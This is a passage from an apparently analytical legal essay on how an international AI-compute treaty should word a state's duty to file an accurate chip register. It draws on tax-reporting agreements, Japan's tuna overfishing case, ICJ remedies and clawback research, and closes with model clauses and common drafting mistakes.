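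The seabed treaty is also more lenient than general law in one respect, because it makes a sponsoring state that neglects its duties liable only if damage follows. Under general law, a state is responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm, as the International Court of Justice restated in paragraph 433 of the opinion circulated by the United Nations.

### Tax reports that banks compile

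Governments already exchange large amounts of data that they get from companies. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 US law, requires foreign banks to identify accounts held by American taxpayers. Many governments have signed agreements under which banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the United States. The US template for such agreements, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), has unusually detailed provisions for handling faulty company records.

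The basic duty in article 2 is worded as an obligation of result. Each government "shall obtain" the listed information on all reportable accounts and exchange it every year. But the definition of a reportable account softens this duty considerably. If a bank applies the checks in the agreement's annex and they do not identify an account as American, the account is not reportable. A government that leaves it out has therefore filed a complete return, even if the holder is a US citizen.

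This technique makes the required result depend on what a careful search finds. A compute treaty could likewise exempt a chip from reporting if the operator followed an agreed counting procedure and did not find it. State A would then have to report the leased chips if the procedure required a walk through the hall, but not if it covered only the operator's own asset records. The other parties would be accepting that a register could be legally complete with thousands of chips missing from it.

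The tax template also specifies whose records determine whether an identifier is available, but the draft compute agreement by Scher and colleagues does not. For accounts that already existed in mid-2014, the government may omit a US taxpayer number that is not in the bank's own records, subject to a later commitment to collect such numbers. In that case, it must supply the account holder's date of birth if the bank has it.

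Article 5 of the template separates small errors from serious ones:

| | Minor and administrative errors | Significant non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | One authority has reason to believe that errors led to incorrect or incomplete reporting | One authority determines that there is significant non-compliance concerning a particular institution |
| What the other government must do | Apply its domestic law, including penalties, to obtain corrected data | Apply its domestic law, including penalties, to address the problem |
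| What happens if that fails | Article 5 sets no further sanction for a minor error | After 18 months, the United States treats the institution as non-participating |

Anyone who makes certain payments from US sources to a non-participating bank has to withhold 30% of them. The final sanction therefore falls on the bank, not on the government that passed on its data. The template gives the partner government no matching power over American banks.

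The two governments need not settle who was at fault before the process starts. Under arrangements with Slovakia and Mauritius that Law Insider quotes, the authority that receives the data may find significant non-compliance whether the failure is attributable to the other government or to the bank.

A government would be taking a risk if it read article 5 as protecting it from all responsibility. The article obliges the government to enforce its own law, so it breaches that duty if it ignores a notice. A special compliance procedure also doesn't automatically replace the general rules on state responsibility. In the climate opinion, the Court considered the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, which is non-adversarial and non-punitive and cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. The Court found no sign that the parties had meant the committee to exclude those general rules. If the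 parties to a compute treaty wanted a sanction on the operator to be the only consequence of a faulty record, they would be wise to say so expressly.

In a compute treaty, the parties could agree to stop selling chips to an operator that will not correct its records, which might frighten it more than a fine would. But the timetable would have to be much shorter. If State A's 2,200 missing chips can reach the draft agreement's training limit in 13 days, they could do so about 40 times in 18 months.

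### Japan's southern bluefin tuna

The tax agreements put the final sanction on the company, whereas in the tuna fishery the country whose vessels had overfished lost part of its quota. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a total allowable catch and divides it among its members, who report what their fleets catch. Governments depend on fishing companies and skippers for these figures, much as State A's ministry depends on the operator.

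Japan officially reported catches within its limits for the 2003 and 2004 seasons. Its 2006 report to the CCSBT, *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season*, lists 5,770 tonnes against a limit of 5,839 for 2003, and 5,982 tonnes against a limit of 6,007 for 2004. For the 2005 season, Japan reported 7,855 tonnes, 1,790 more than its allocation of 6,065.

Market records suggested a much larger problem. In 2006 an independent panel reviewed how much southern bluefin tuna was on sale in Japan. From its findings, the commission concluded that longline vessels had been taking very large unreported catches since at least the early 1990s. The panel's report is confidential, but *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) describes the conclusions the commission made public. It was uncertain which countries'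 fleets had taken the fish, but the commission's scientists assumed that Japanese vessels had taken a significant proportion. If so, Japan's true catches were at least double the reported ones.

There had been warnings. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longline vessels, 40 of them identifiably Japanese, in a fishing area that Japan had officially closed. Japan then tightened some of its rules. In the late 1990s somebody submitted an analysis of the market data to the commission's scientists but later withdrew it because of doubts about the statistics. The two governments agreed to an independent review only after Australia presented new analyses in 2005. A tribunal testing Japan's diligence would surely have asked why nobody compared sales with catches sooner.

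The market data had weaknesses. Polacheck and Davies explain that the same fish could be counted at more than one wholesale market, that some fish bypassed the auctions, and that imports were mixed in with the Japanese catch. A ministry that checks its chip register against sales records should expect similar problems with resellers and direct deliveries. The tuna data were still good enough to reveal a discrepancy that the logbooks had not. According to a later market study for the CCSBT, the commission has used Japanese market data for more than 15 years to look for fish missing from the official records.

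In October 2006 Japan agreed to a cut in its quota from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes a year for five years from 2007. The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006) reported that Japan accepted the cut after admitting overfishing. Australia's fisheries minister, Eric Abetz, called the decision a "just reward" for his government's investigation and diplomacy. World Fishing quotes him as putting Japan's excess catch at up to 178,000 tonnes over 20 years, worth between $6 billion and $8 billion. He attributed the whole amount to Japan, which the commission's scientists were not prepared to do.

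Whether the smaller quota was a penalty is less clear. CCSBT's *Management Measures*, a 2008 paper by the commission's secretariat, confirms the allocation of 3,000 tonnes and its duration but does not describe it as a punishment. The stock was in poor condition, and the commission had also lowered the total allowable catch by 3,115 tonnes, to 11,810. Still, Japan's quota fell by 3,065 tonnes, nearly as much as the total, while Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes, so Japan's conduct seems to have determined at least who bore the loss. If the reduction was meant as repayment, it was lenient, since Japan gave up about 15,300 tonnes over five years, less than a tenth of the minister's upper figure.

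The members negotiated a new quota, and Japan then dealt with its industry, without anybody having to decide whether a skipper's false logbook was an act of Japan. In April 2006, Japan had already started giving each vessel its own quota, requiring a numbered tag on every fish and restricting landings to eight ports, where government inspectors checked them all. Anyone who knowingly bought illegally caught tuna could face up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 yen, or both. At the prices implied by the minister's estimate, the maximum fine would buy well under a tonne of fish. In serious cases, a fisherman could also lose all quota for the next five years, which was probably a much stronger deterrent.

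The case is a warning to State A that its treaty partners may put it at a disadvantage without first proving a breach if the treaty gives them something to allocate, as a compute treaty with national limits on chips would.

### How far to trust an operator's records

Polacheck and Davies write that Japanese fishermen had a reputation for accurate reporting, although the two scientists knew of little independent verification. Data-centre operators may enjoy a similar reputation, since a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips has strong reason to know where they are. But an operator keeps its asset database mainly for its own purposes, such as accounting and maintenance, and a database of what the company owns can be good enough for accounting while leaving out everything it leases.

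The EU has the closest existing scheme for collecting data from data centres. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report annually on energy and water use, among other things. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. At roughly 1.3 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the threshold equals between 350 and 400 chips, whereas the draft compute agreement covers clusters as small as 17. The EU scheme also does not require an inventory of AI chips by model and serial number. A European ministry could use it to find large sites, but would have to collect the entries for a compute register separately.

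The tuna commission's records give some idea of how much first figures can change when a government relies on reports from industry. Members have reported monthly since January 2006, and the CCSBT secretariat's 2008 paper compares the first reports with later revisions. Australia initially reported no catch for January 2008 and later changed this to 2,674 tonnes. Indonesia's figure for March rose from 18 tonnes to 120, and Japan's figure for May fell from 381 tonnes to 317. Chips in a hall are easier to count than fish at sea, but these revisions suggest that a first return from industry is often provisional, even when everyone treats it as a firm number. They do not show that anybody lied.

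The same paper includes a letter from the European Commission, which could not supply monthly catch figures because EU member states had to provide such data only once a quarter. The cause was the EU's own rules, not dishonesty by the fleet. A government would have the same problem if a compute treaty required a register every 90 days but its own law obliged operators to report only once a year. It could not blame the operators for being late, since they would have met the only deadline it had given them.

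### What State A would owe

If State A has breached its treaty, it must first perform the duty it neglected. In paragraph 446 of the United Nations text of the climate opinion, the Court said that a tribunal could order a state with an inadequate climate pledge to adopt an adequate one. By close analogy, a tribunal could order State A to file a register that lists 26,200 chips at the site.

State A must also end any breach that is still continuing. According to the Court, this may mean revoking administrative or legislative measures that are themselves wrongful. A secrecy rule that stopped officials from checking operators' records might be such a measure. In appropriate circumstances, the other parties can also ask for assurances that the breach will not happen again. A commitment to audit every large site from the hall to the register would be worth more than a promise to be more careful,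 because inspectors could later check whether State A had kept it.

Satisfaction can be a public acknowledgement, an expression of regret or a formal apology. A tribunal's declaration that State A broke the treaty may itself be enough, as it was in *Pulp Mills*.

To receive compensation, a claimant must prove a loss and show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court rejected the suggestion that judges should presume this link, but held that a state can still owe compensation when its conduct was only one of several causes.

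Suppose the treaty limited State B's active chips to the total that State A declared, and State B switched off 2,200 of them for six months to stay within the limit. The lost rental income is measurable damage, but State B would still have to show that customers would have rented those chips. If half would have stood idle anyway, State A's register caused no loss of income from that half. The cost of an extra inspection might be recoverable too, but not if the inspectors had planned the visit before anyone suspected an error.

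State B may also feel less secure once it learns that thousands of chips were missing from the register, but that feeling can't be valued in money. Oyarzábal (2026) explains in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* that, in the general law between states, compensation covers financially assessable damage, while an affront to a state that involves no such damage is a matter for satisfaction.

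The International Law Commission began to study compensation in more detail with a first report by Mārtiņš Paparinskis in March 2026. In his speech on the report that July, Oyarzábal argued that the rules should take account of the kind of obligation breached. He also noted that the 2001 commentary mentions several factors that can bear on causation, including whether officials caused the harm deliberately and whether the rule was meant to prevent that sort of harm. Both factors could matter to State A. If a register exists so that other governments can plan around it, losses from relying on a wrong figure are the sort of harm the rule was meant to prevent. A tribunal may also be readier to find the causal link if officials filed a figure that they knew to be false.

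A party can complain about a breach even if it has suffered no loss. The Court held that every party to the climate treaties has a legal interest in protecting the treaties' main obligations to limit emissions, because the treaties protect a common interest. The same reasoning would probably apply to a treaty to prevent dangerous AI training. A party that had suffered no loss could then demand that State A end the breach and give assurances, but could not claim compensation for itself.

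### Recovering the cost from the operator

State A's duties to its treaty partners do not depend on what it can recover from the company. Under article 32 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to make reparation. If State A's courts acquit the company, or the company goes bankrupt, State A still owes whatever it owed before.

Whether the ministry can recover anything depends on domestic law, and heavily on what parliament enacted before the error. An operator that forged its records would probably face criminal charges and a claim for damages in most countries. An operator that left out leased chips in good faith might have broken no rule if the regulation required it to report only chips it owned. The ministry would then be partly at fault for not requiring operators to report leased chips as well.

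A ministry whose officials doubted the figure but filed it anyway would have the hardest time recovering money from the operator. The operator could reply that the figure had not misled the ministry, and that the ministry could have avoided the dispute by sending someone to count.

Seeking recovery from a company afterwards is also a poor substitute for putting pressure on it beforehand. Japan's threat to withdraw a vessel's quota gave fishermen a reason to report honestly that did not depend on a lawsuit. A state might similarly threaten to withdraw a data centre operator's licence or its permission to import more chips.

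### When the owner, operator and site are in different states

So far, only one government in the example could be at fault. Suppose instead that a company in State B owns the leased chips, the operator has its headquarters in State C, and the hall is in State A. Each government might assume that one of the others will declare the chips.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues points to State A, because each party must deal with the clusters within its jurisdiction. The tax template, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC*, has a similar rule. A bank resident in the partner country reports there, but the rule excludes its branches abroad. Location is a sensible basis for chips as well, because State A can most easily send officials into the hall.

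State A would therefore be responsible for the gap in its register even though the lease is kept in State B. State C would be in breach only if the treaty obliged it to supervise its companies' operations abroad. State B would be in breach if it had its own duty to report exports and neglected it. If State B knew that State A was concealing the chips and helped it do so, State B could also be responsible for that assistance under article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

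State A cannot defeat a claim by pointing to the other two. The Court held, in paragraphs 430 and 431 of the opinion published by the United Nations, that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoer separately. Where several states contributed to the same injury, a tribunal can divide responsibility among them. State B's failure to report its exports might therefore reduce what State A has to pay, but State A's register would still be wrong. If State B were the claimant, article 39 would let a tribunal consider State B's own negligence when setting compensation.

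The tuna commission found a practical way to compare records across borders. An authority in the country that caught the fish validates a document that travels with each export, the importing member sends its copy to the secretariat, and the secretariat reconciles the export and import records. For chips, State B could certify the shipment and State A could confirm its arrival at a named site. A lease of 2,200 chips would then be recorded outside the operator's database. The method depends on governments submitting their documents, and the CCSBT secretariat reported in 2008 that members were increasingly sending theirs late.

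### The three versions decided

The table applies where State A has no agreed tolerance or correction period that covers the error. Its last column is for the special case in which domestic law made the operator responsible for filing on the state's behalf.

| What happened | Treaty requires an accurate register | Treaty requires reasonable steps | Treaty requires reasonable steps and the operator files for the state |
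|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's database omitted leased chips | Breach | Probably a breach, because the ministry could have compared the figure with import records | Probably a breach, because the operator's carelessness in preparing the filing is also the state's |
| The operator forged its records and they passed a competent audit | Breach | Probably no breach | Breach, because the forgery is the state's own act |
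| Officials doubted the figure and filed it anyway | Breach | Breach | Breach, if officials let the operator's entry stand despite their doubts |

The consequences differ more than the first column suggests. With the leased chips, State A should file a corrected register and start using its import records. With the forged records, it should make the same correction, but it can also credibly present itself as a victim and prosecute the operator, much as South Korea tried to separate its government from its scientists. That would not undo the breach of a strict duty, but it should make the other parties less inclined to retaliate.

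State A has the most to repair in the version where its officials ignored their doubts. Its partners could reasonably ask for a public acknowledgement and for outside checks on future registers, because they now have little trust in the ministry's word. They could not demand money just because the officials ignored their doubts. In all three versions, State A owes no compensation if no government lost anything by relying on the figure of 24,000.

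## Choosing the words of the duty

State A's treaty requires "an accurate register" but doesn't say whether fault matters, on which day the figures had to be true or whether a correction helps. State A's lawyers have therefore been able to argue about all three, and a tribunal has to work out the answers. The negotiators could have settled each question in a sentence. US securities law settles the question of fault in its clawback rule, which requires a company to take back executives' bonuses if it awarded them on the basis of results that it later corrects. As JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* explains, the rule applies regardless of fault, so no court has to infer from its purpose whether an honest mistake counts.

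### Five model clauses

The model clauses below share two definitions. The reference date is the last day of each quarter, and the register is due 30 days later. A register is accurate if it lists all the AI chips, and only those, that were at a covered site on the reference date, regardless of who owned them.

- Strict clause: "Each Party shall submit an accurate register. An inaccurate register is a breach regardless of fault."
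- Tolerance clause: "Each Party shall submit an accurate register. A difference of no more than 1% at any site and 300 chips in total is not a breach, unless the Party suspected it when filing."
- Correction clause: "Each Party shall submit an accurate register. An error is not a breach if the Party did not suspect it when filing, reports it within three days of discovering it and before inspectors raise it, and corrects it within 30 days."
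- Knowledge clause: "Each Party shall submit a register that is accurate to the best of its knowledge after reasonable inquiry."
- Layered clause: "(1) Each Party shall submit a register by the due date. (2) Entries for chips that public bodies operate shall be accurate. (3) Each Party shall take all reasonable steps to make the entries for private operators' chips accurate. (4) Each Party shall maintain a national reporting system that compares operators' returns with import records and samples the chips in every hall that holds more than 1,000. (5) Each Party shall correct any error within 30 days of discovering it or receiving notice of it."

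The limit of 300 chips in the tolerance clause suits the training limit in the draft superintelligence agreement, and a treaty with a higher training limit could allow more.

| Clause | Operator's database omitted leased chips | Operator's forged records passed an audit | Officials doubted the figure and filed it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Tolerance | Breach, because the gap exceeds both limits | Breach, because the gap exceeds both limits | Breach, and it would be one even if the gap were small |
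| Correction | Breach, because inspectors found the gap first | Breach, because inspectors found the gap first | Breach, because officials suspected the error when they filed |
| Knowledge | Probably a breach; depends on whether reasonable inquiry includes checking import records | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Layered | Breach, because the ministry did not make the required comparison | Depends on whether the ministry ran both required checks and corrects the register in time | Breach |

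The correction clause does not help State A in any of the three versions. If the ministry had discovered the leased chips a week before the inspection and reported them, it would have committed no breach, even though it had filed the same register with the same lack of care. The clause rewards a state for reporting an error before inspectors find it. The US programme under which industrial sites report their greenhouse gas emissions is more lenient. According to EPA's *What must I do if I discover a substantive error* (2016), an operator that discovers an error affecting the reported quantity has 45 days to correct it and can ask for 30 more. The EPA explains that an operator also has 45 days if the regulator raises the error, and can use them to show that there was none. A treaty could copy this, but a state would then lose little by keeping quiet until an inspector noticed the error.

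The outcome under the tolerance clause depends heavily on its numbers. If the only limit were 1% of the national total, State A would be in breach only in the version where officials doubted the figure. Borrowing a figure from another treaty can have odd results. One Kyoto Protocol test, in a decision published by the UN climate treaty body (UNFCCC), was whether a party had left out a source category that made up 7% or more of its emissions. State A's data centre holds about 6.3% of the country's true total of chips, so under a 7% rule State A could have omitted the whole site.

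The layered clause can be stricter than the knowledge clause, although both require only effort on private data. In the version with forged records, State A's auditors examined the operator's documents competently, which probably counts as reasonable inquiry. But the layered clause also requires sampling the chips in the hall, so State A is in breach if the auditors never did so. The ministry that overlooked the leased chips cannot argue that a reasonable official would not have consulted the import records, because the treaty required it to consult them. Its failure to do so would have been a breach even if the register had turned out to be correct.

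### The case for strict wording

Strict wording makes a breach much easier to prove. The inspectors' count of 26,200 is enough, without the ministry's emails or audit files. This matters most between governments that distrust each other, since they are the least likely to hand them over.

Strict wording should also encourage checking, because a ministry that will answer for any error has a reason to look for errors before it files. The US clawback rule offers some evidence. Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper on US public companies from 2019 to 2024. The paper compares companies that first adopted a clawback policy because of the 2022 rule with companies that already had one. The newly covered companies hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. They did not raise their chief executives'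 pay to make up for the risk, although critics had predicted they would. It is still unknown whether they now misreport less, because errors in accounts often take years to surface.

The best reply is that a party that will suffer for any error also has a reason to hide the errors it finds. Before 2022, some US companies had clawback policies that let them take back managers' pay only if the company "restated" its accounts, the formal correction for errors large enough to matter to investors. Companies could correct smaller errors through a less conspicuous "revision". Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, checked revisions against official guidance and common benchmarks for whether an error is that large. About 29% met at least one criterion, which suggests that they should have been restatements. These suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when managers stood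 to lose pay through a restatement. The pattern was especially clear where the company could take back the pay without showing misconduct, the closest match to a strict treaty clause.

Thompson's earlier results showed a larger difference. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), companies with clawback policies corrected 70.1% of their material misstatements through revisions, compared with 26.8% for companies without them. The published estimates are safer to use, but even these come from companies that had chosen whether to adopt a clawback, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

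Pyzoha (2013) avoids that problem by using an experiment, but addresses a narrower question. In it, 60 finance executives responded to an auditor who proposed a correction that would trigger a clawback. Executives with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to agree, though they resisted less when the auditor specialised in their industry. All of them faced a clawback, so the experiment measured the effect of having more pay at stake and did not compare a strict rule with a lenient one.

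A strict duty can even discourage checking. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, analyses a seller who is strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about in advance. The seller has a reason to do too much secret testing, to withdraw or fix the product before the public notices the harm. But it also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. A ministry under the strict clause could likewise be tempted to check too little if it expected an audit to uncover a gap it could not keep quiet.

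These findings concern companies, and mostly managers whose own pay was at stake. A civil servant who corrects a compute register does not usually lose a bonus, though a minister might lose their job. The evidence shows that strictness can reduce candour, but it is a poor guide to how large the reduction would be under a treaty.

The US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), addressed the labelling problem by applying the 2022 rule to both large and small corrections. Peirce (2022), one of its commissioners, objected that the SEC had not substantiated its concern about companies choosing the convenient label, and wanted the rule to cover only material errors. Thompson's estimates give the concern some support. Negotiators who choose the tolerance clause should therefore require a state to report every difference it finds, including those it considers small enough to excuse,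 so that the ministry does not decide which errors the other parties hear about.

### The case for effort-based wording

Under the strict clause, even careful states would regularly be in breach over trivial errors, so a finding of breach would no longer distinguish a typing mistake from a hidden data centre. Effort-based wording avoids this. It also suits figures that a ministry gets from companies, since it requires the government to check them, which it can do.

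A tolerance deals with trivial errors equally well, and nobody has to judge effort. The argument about private data is harder to answer, although other governments are even less able than State A to stop a company from lying.

Effort-based wording is dangerous when it depends on what the state knows. A ministry that never sends anyone to a data hall will discover few errors, so its register will always be accurate to the best of its knowledge. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* summarises a 1992 analysis of this problem by the economist Steven Shavell. In that analysis, strict liability gives people the right incentive to find out about a risk, whereas under a negligence rule the incentive depends on whether the court also judges their decision to inform themselves.

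The words "after reasonable inquiry" in the knowledge clause require a tribunal to judge State A's decision not to check its own import records, which State A then has to explain. Without those words, State A would probably not be in breach in the version with the leased chips, because its officials did not know the declaration was inaccurate. The phrase "every reasonable effort" in the nuclear Additional Protocol has a similar effect, whereas the IMF's standard, "best of its ability", leaves more room to argue about what a state could have done.

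A ministry may still reduce inquiry to a thick manual of checks that nobody carries out. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that countries should not exempt a company from liability solely because it has adopted a compliance programme that appears effective. Jodi Short studied hundreds of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that companies that promised to police themselves complied better under certain conditions. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short reports that watching these companies worked better than warning them. If a treaty uses the knowledge clause, its inspectors should therefore be able to examine the ministry's checks as well as the chips.

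### Making it worthwhile to report an error

Neither kind of wording alone gives a state enough reason to look for errors and then admit them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, reached a similar conclusion about companies whose employees break the law. Under strict liability, a company that investigates its staff may expose itself to penalties it would otherwise have escaped. If liability depends only on whether the company performed its duties, a careful company pays nothing for the harm its business still causes, so it does too much of that business.

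Arlen and Kraakman favour a mixture for most situations. The law sets a high penalty and lowers it for companies that monitor their staff and report wrongdoing, but even a company that did everything right still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the harm is $1 million and the authorities detect one case in four, that company pays

$1 million ÷ 0.25 = $4 million

when they catch it. On average, over detected and undetected cases, it pays $1 million, the harm it caused.

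*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds the possibility that violators report themselves. A company that faces a one-in-four chance of paying $4 million should be willing to report itself if it then pays slightly less than $1 million for certain. The authorities do not have to search for that company, and it no longer risks the larger penalty.

The same arithmetic shows how much a treaty must reduce the penalty for states that correct their own errors. Suppose inspectors would find a quarter of hidden errors, and the treaty halves the penalty for self-reporting. A state that cares only about the average outcome will keep quiet, because half the penalty for certain is worse than a one-in-four chance of the full penalty. The reduction must exceed three-quarters before reporting is the better choice, or somewhat less if the state dislikes risk.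 The correction clause removes the breach altogether, which is more than enough, provided that inspectors have some real chance of finding errors.

Denmark's experience with aviation safety suggests that publicity can affect reporting as much as punishment. In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to disclose the contents of pilots' and operators' reports under the freedom of information act, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In 2001 a new law made it illegal for people not to report a safety occurrence and for the authorities to disclose reports. It also barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. In ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark told other governments that flight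 safety reports had since risen by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Because the duty, the secrecy and the immunity began together, the increase does not show which of them mattered most.

*Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how American air traffic controllers also began to report far more, and more candidly, after they got a voluntary safety programme of their own.

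Pilots and controllers are more like the technicians and operators who send figures to State A's ministry than like the ministry itself. State A could promise not to prosecute operators for honest errors they report, while keeping heavy penalties for staying silent or forging figures. It cannot keep corrections secret from its treaty partners, since they need the corrected number. But the parties could agree to share corrections only among themselves and the inspectors, which would spare a minister bad publicity.

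A treaty could reasonably withdraw the benefit of the correction clause from a state that has reported the same kind of error several times. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that US companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. In an earlier version of the paper, they had found strong evidence of better performance only at facilities with clean records.

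The layered clause departs from Arlen and Kraakman's advice in one respect, because State A faces no consequence if it ran every required check, was deceived by forged records and corrected the register on time. Negotiators who find this too lenient could still count the missing chips against State A's allowance, much as the IMF usually reclaims loan instalments it paid on wrong figures. With that addition, the layered clause seems the best arrangement for a country whose chips are mostly in private hands. Negotiators must agree on which checks to require, which is demanding. If they cannot agree, the tolerance clause is simpler and still quite easy to enforce.

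### Common drafting mistakes

| Wording | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure that its register is accurate", where the parties want a guarantee | A tribunal may read it as a duty of effort, because companies supply the figures | "The register shall be accurate, regardless of fault" |
| "accurate", with no reference date | Chips that arrive between the count and the filing can make an honest register wrong | Name the day on which the figures must be true |
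| "accurate", with no mention of completeness | A state can argue that every chip it listed exists | Define an accurate register as one that lists every chip |
| "shall use its best efforts to submit an accurate register by 30 January" | The softer words cover the filing and the deadline as well as the accuracy | Put filing and accuracy in separate sentences |
| "errors below 1% are not a breach" | A large country can leave out a whole site, or knowingly file a wrong figure | Set limits for each site and for the total, and exclude errors the state suspects |
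| "may submit corrections at any time" | Nobody knows whether a correction prevents a breach | State the effect of a correction and when the period for it begins |
| "serial numbers where available" | The parties can disagree about whose records count | Name the records, as the US tax agreements do for taxpayer numbers |

A missing reference date is the easiest of these mistakes to fix. The US rules on greenhouse gas reports, in eCFR's *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements*, separate the date of the facts from the filing date. A report covers a calendar year and gives the facility's owners as of 31 December. It is normally due the following 31 March, but the deadline for the 2025 reports moved to 30 October 2026, with no change to the facts the figures had to match.

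The same rules require an operator to identify each figure it substituted for missing data and to keep its records for at least three years. A compute treaty could adopt both requirements. State A's officials could then have met the deadline honestly by filing 24,000 and marking the entry as unverified. Their files would also still exist when a tribunal asked what they had known.

Precise verbs and dates are not enough if a clause is vague about what a state must count. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, "AI chips" may include hardware that was not designed for AI but could be effectively repurposed for it, and a tighter definition is left to an annex. Until that annex exists, two honest ministries could count the same hall and reach different totals. A closed list of chip models, which the parties update as new ones appear, would prevent this.

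The draft also treats chips in separate places as one cluster if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. Suppose a company keeps ten H100s in each of two buildings. Neither group is large enough to declare, but if a technician connects them with a link above that speed, they become a covered cluster of 20. The register would then be incomplete even though no chip had moved, so the ministry would have to ask operators about the connections between their chips as well as the chips themselves.
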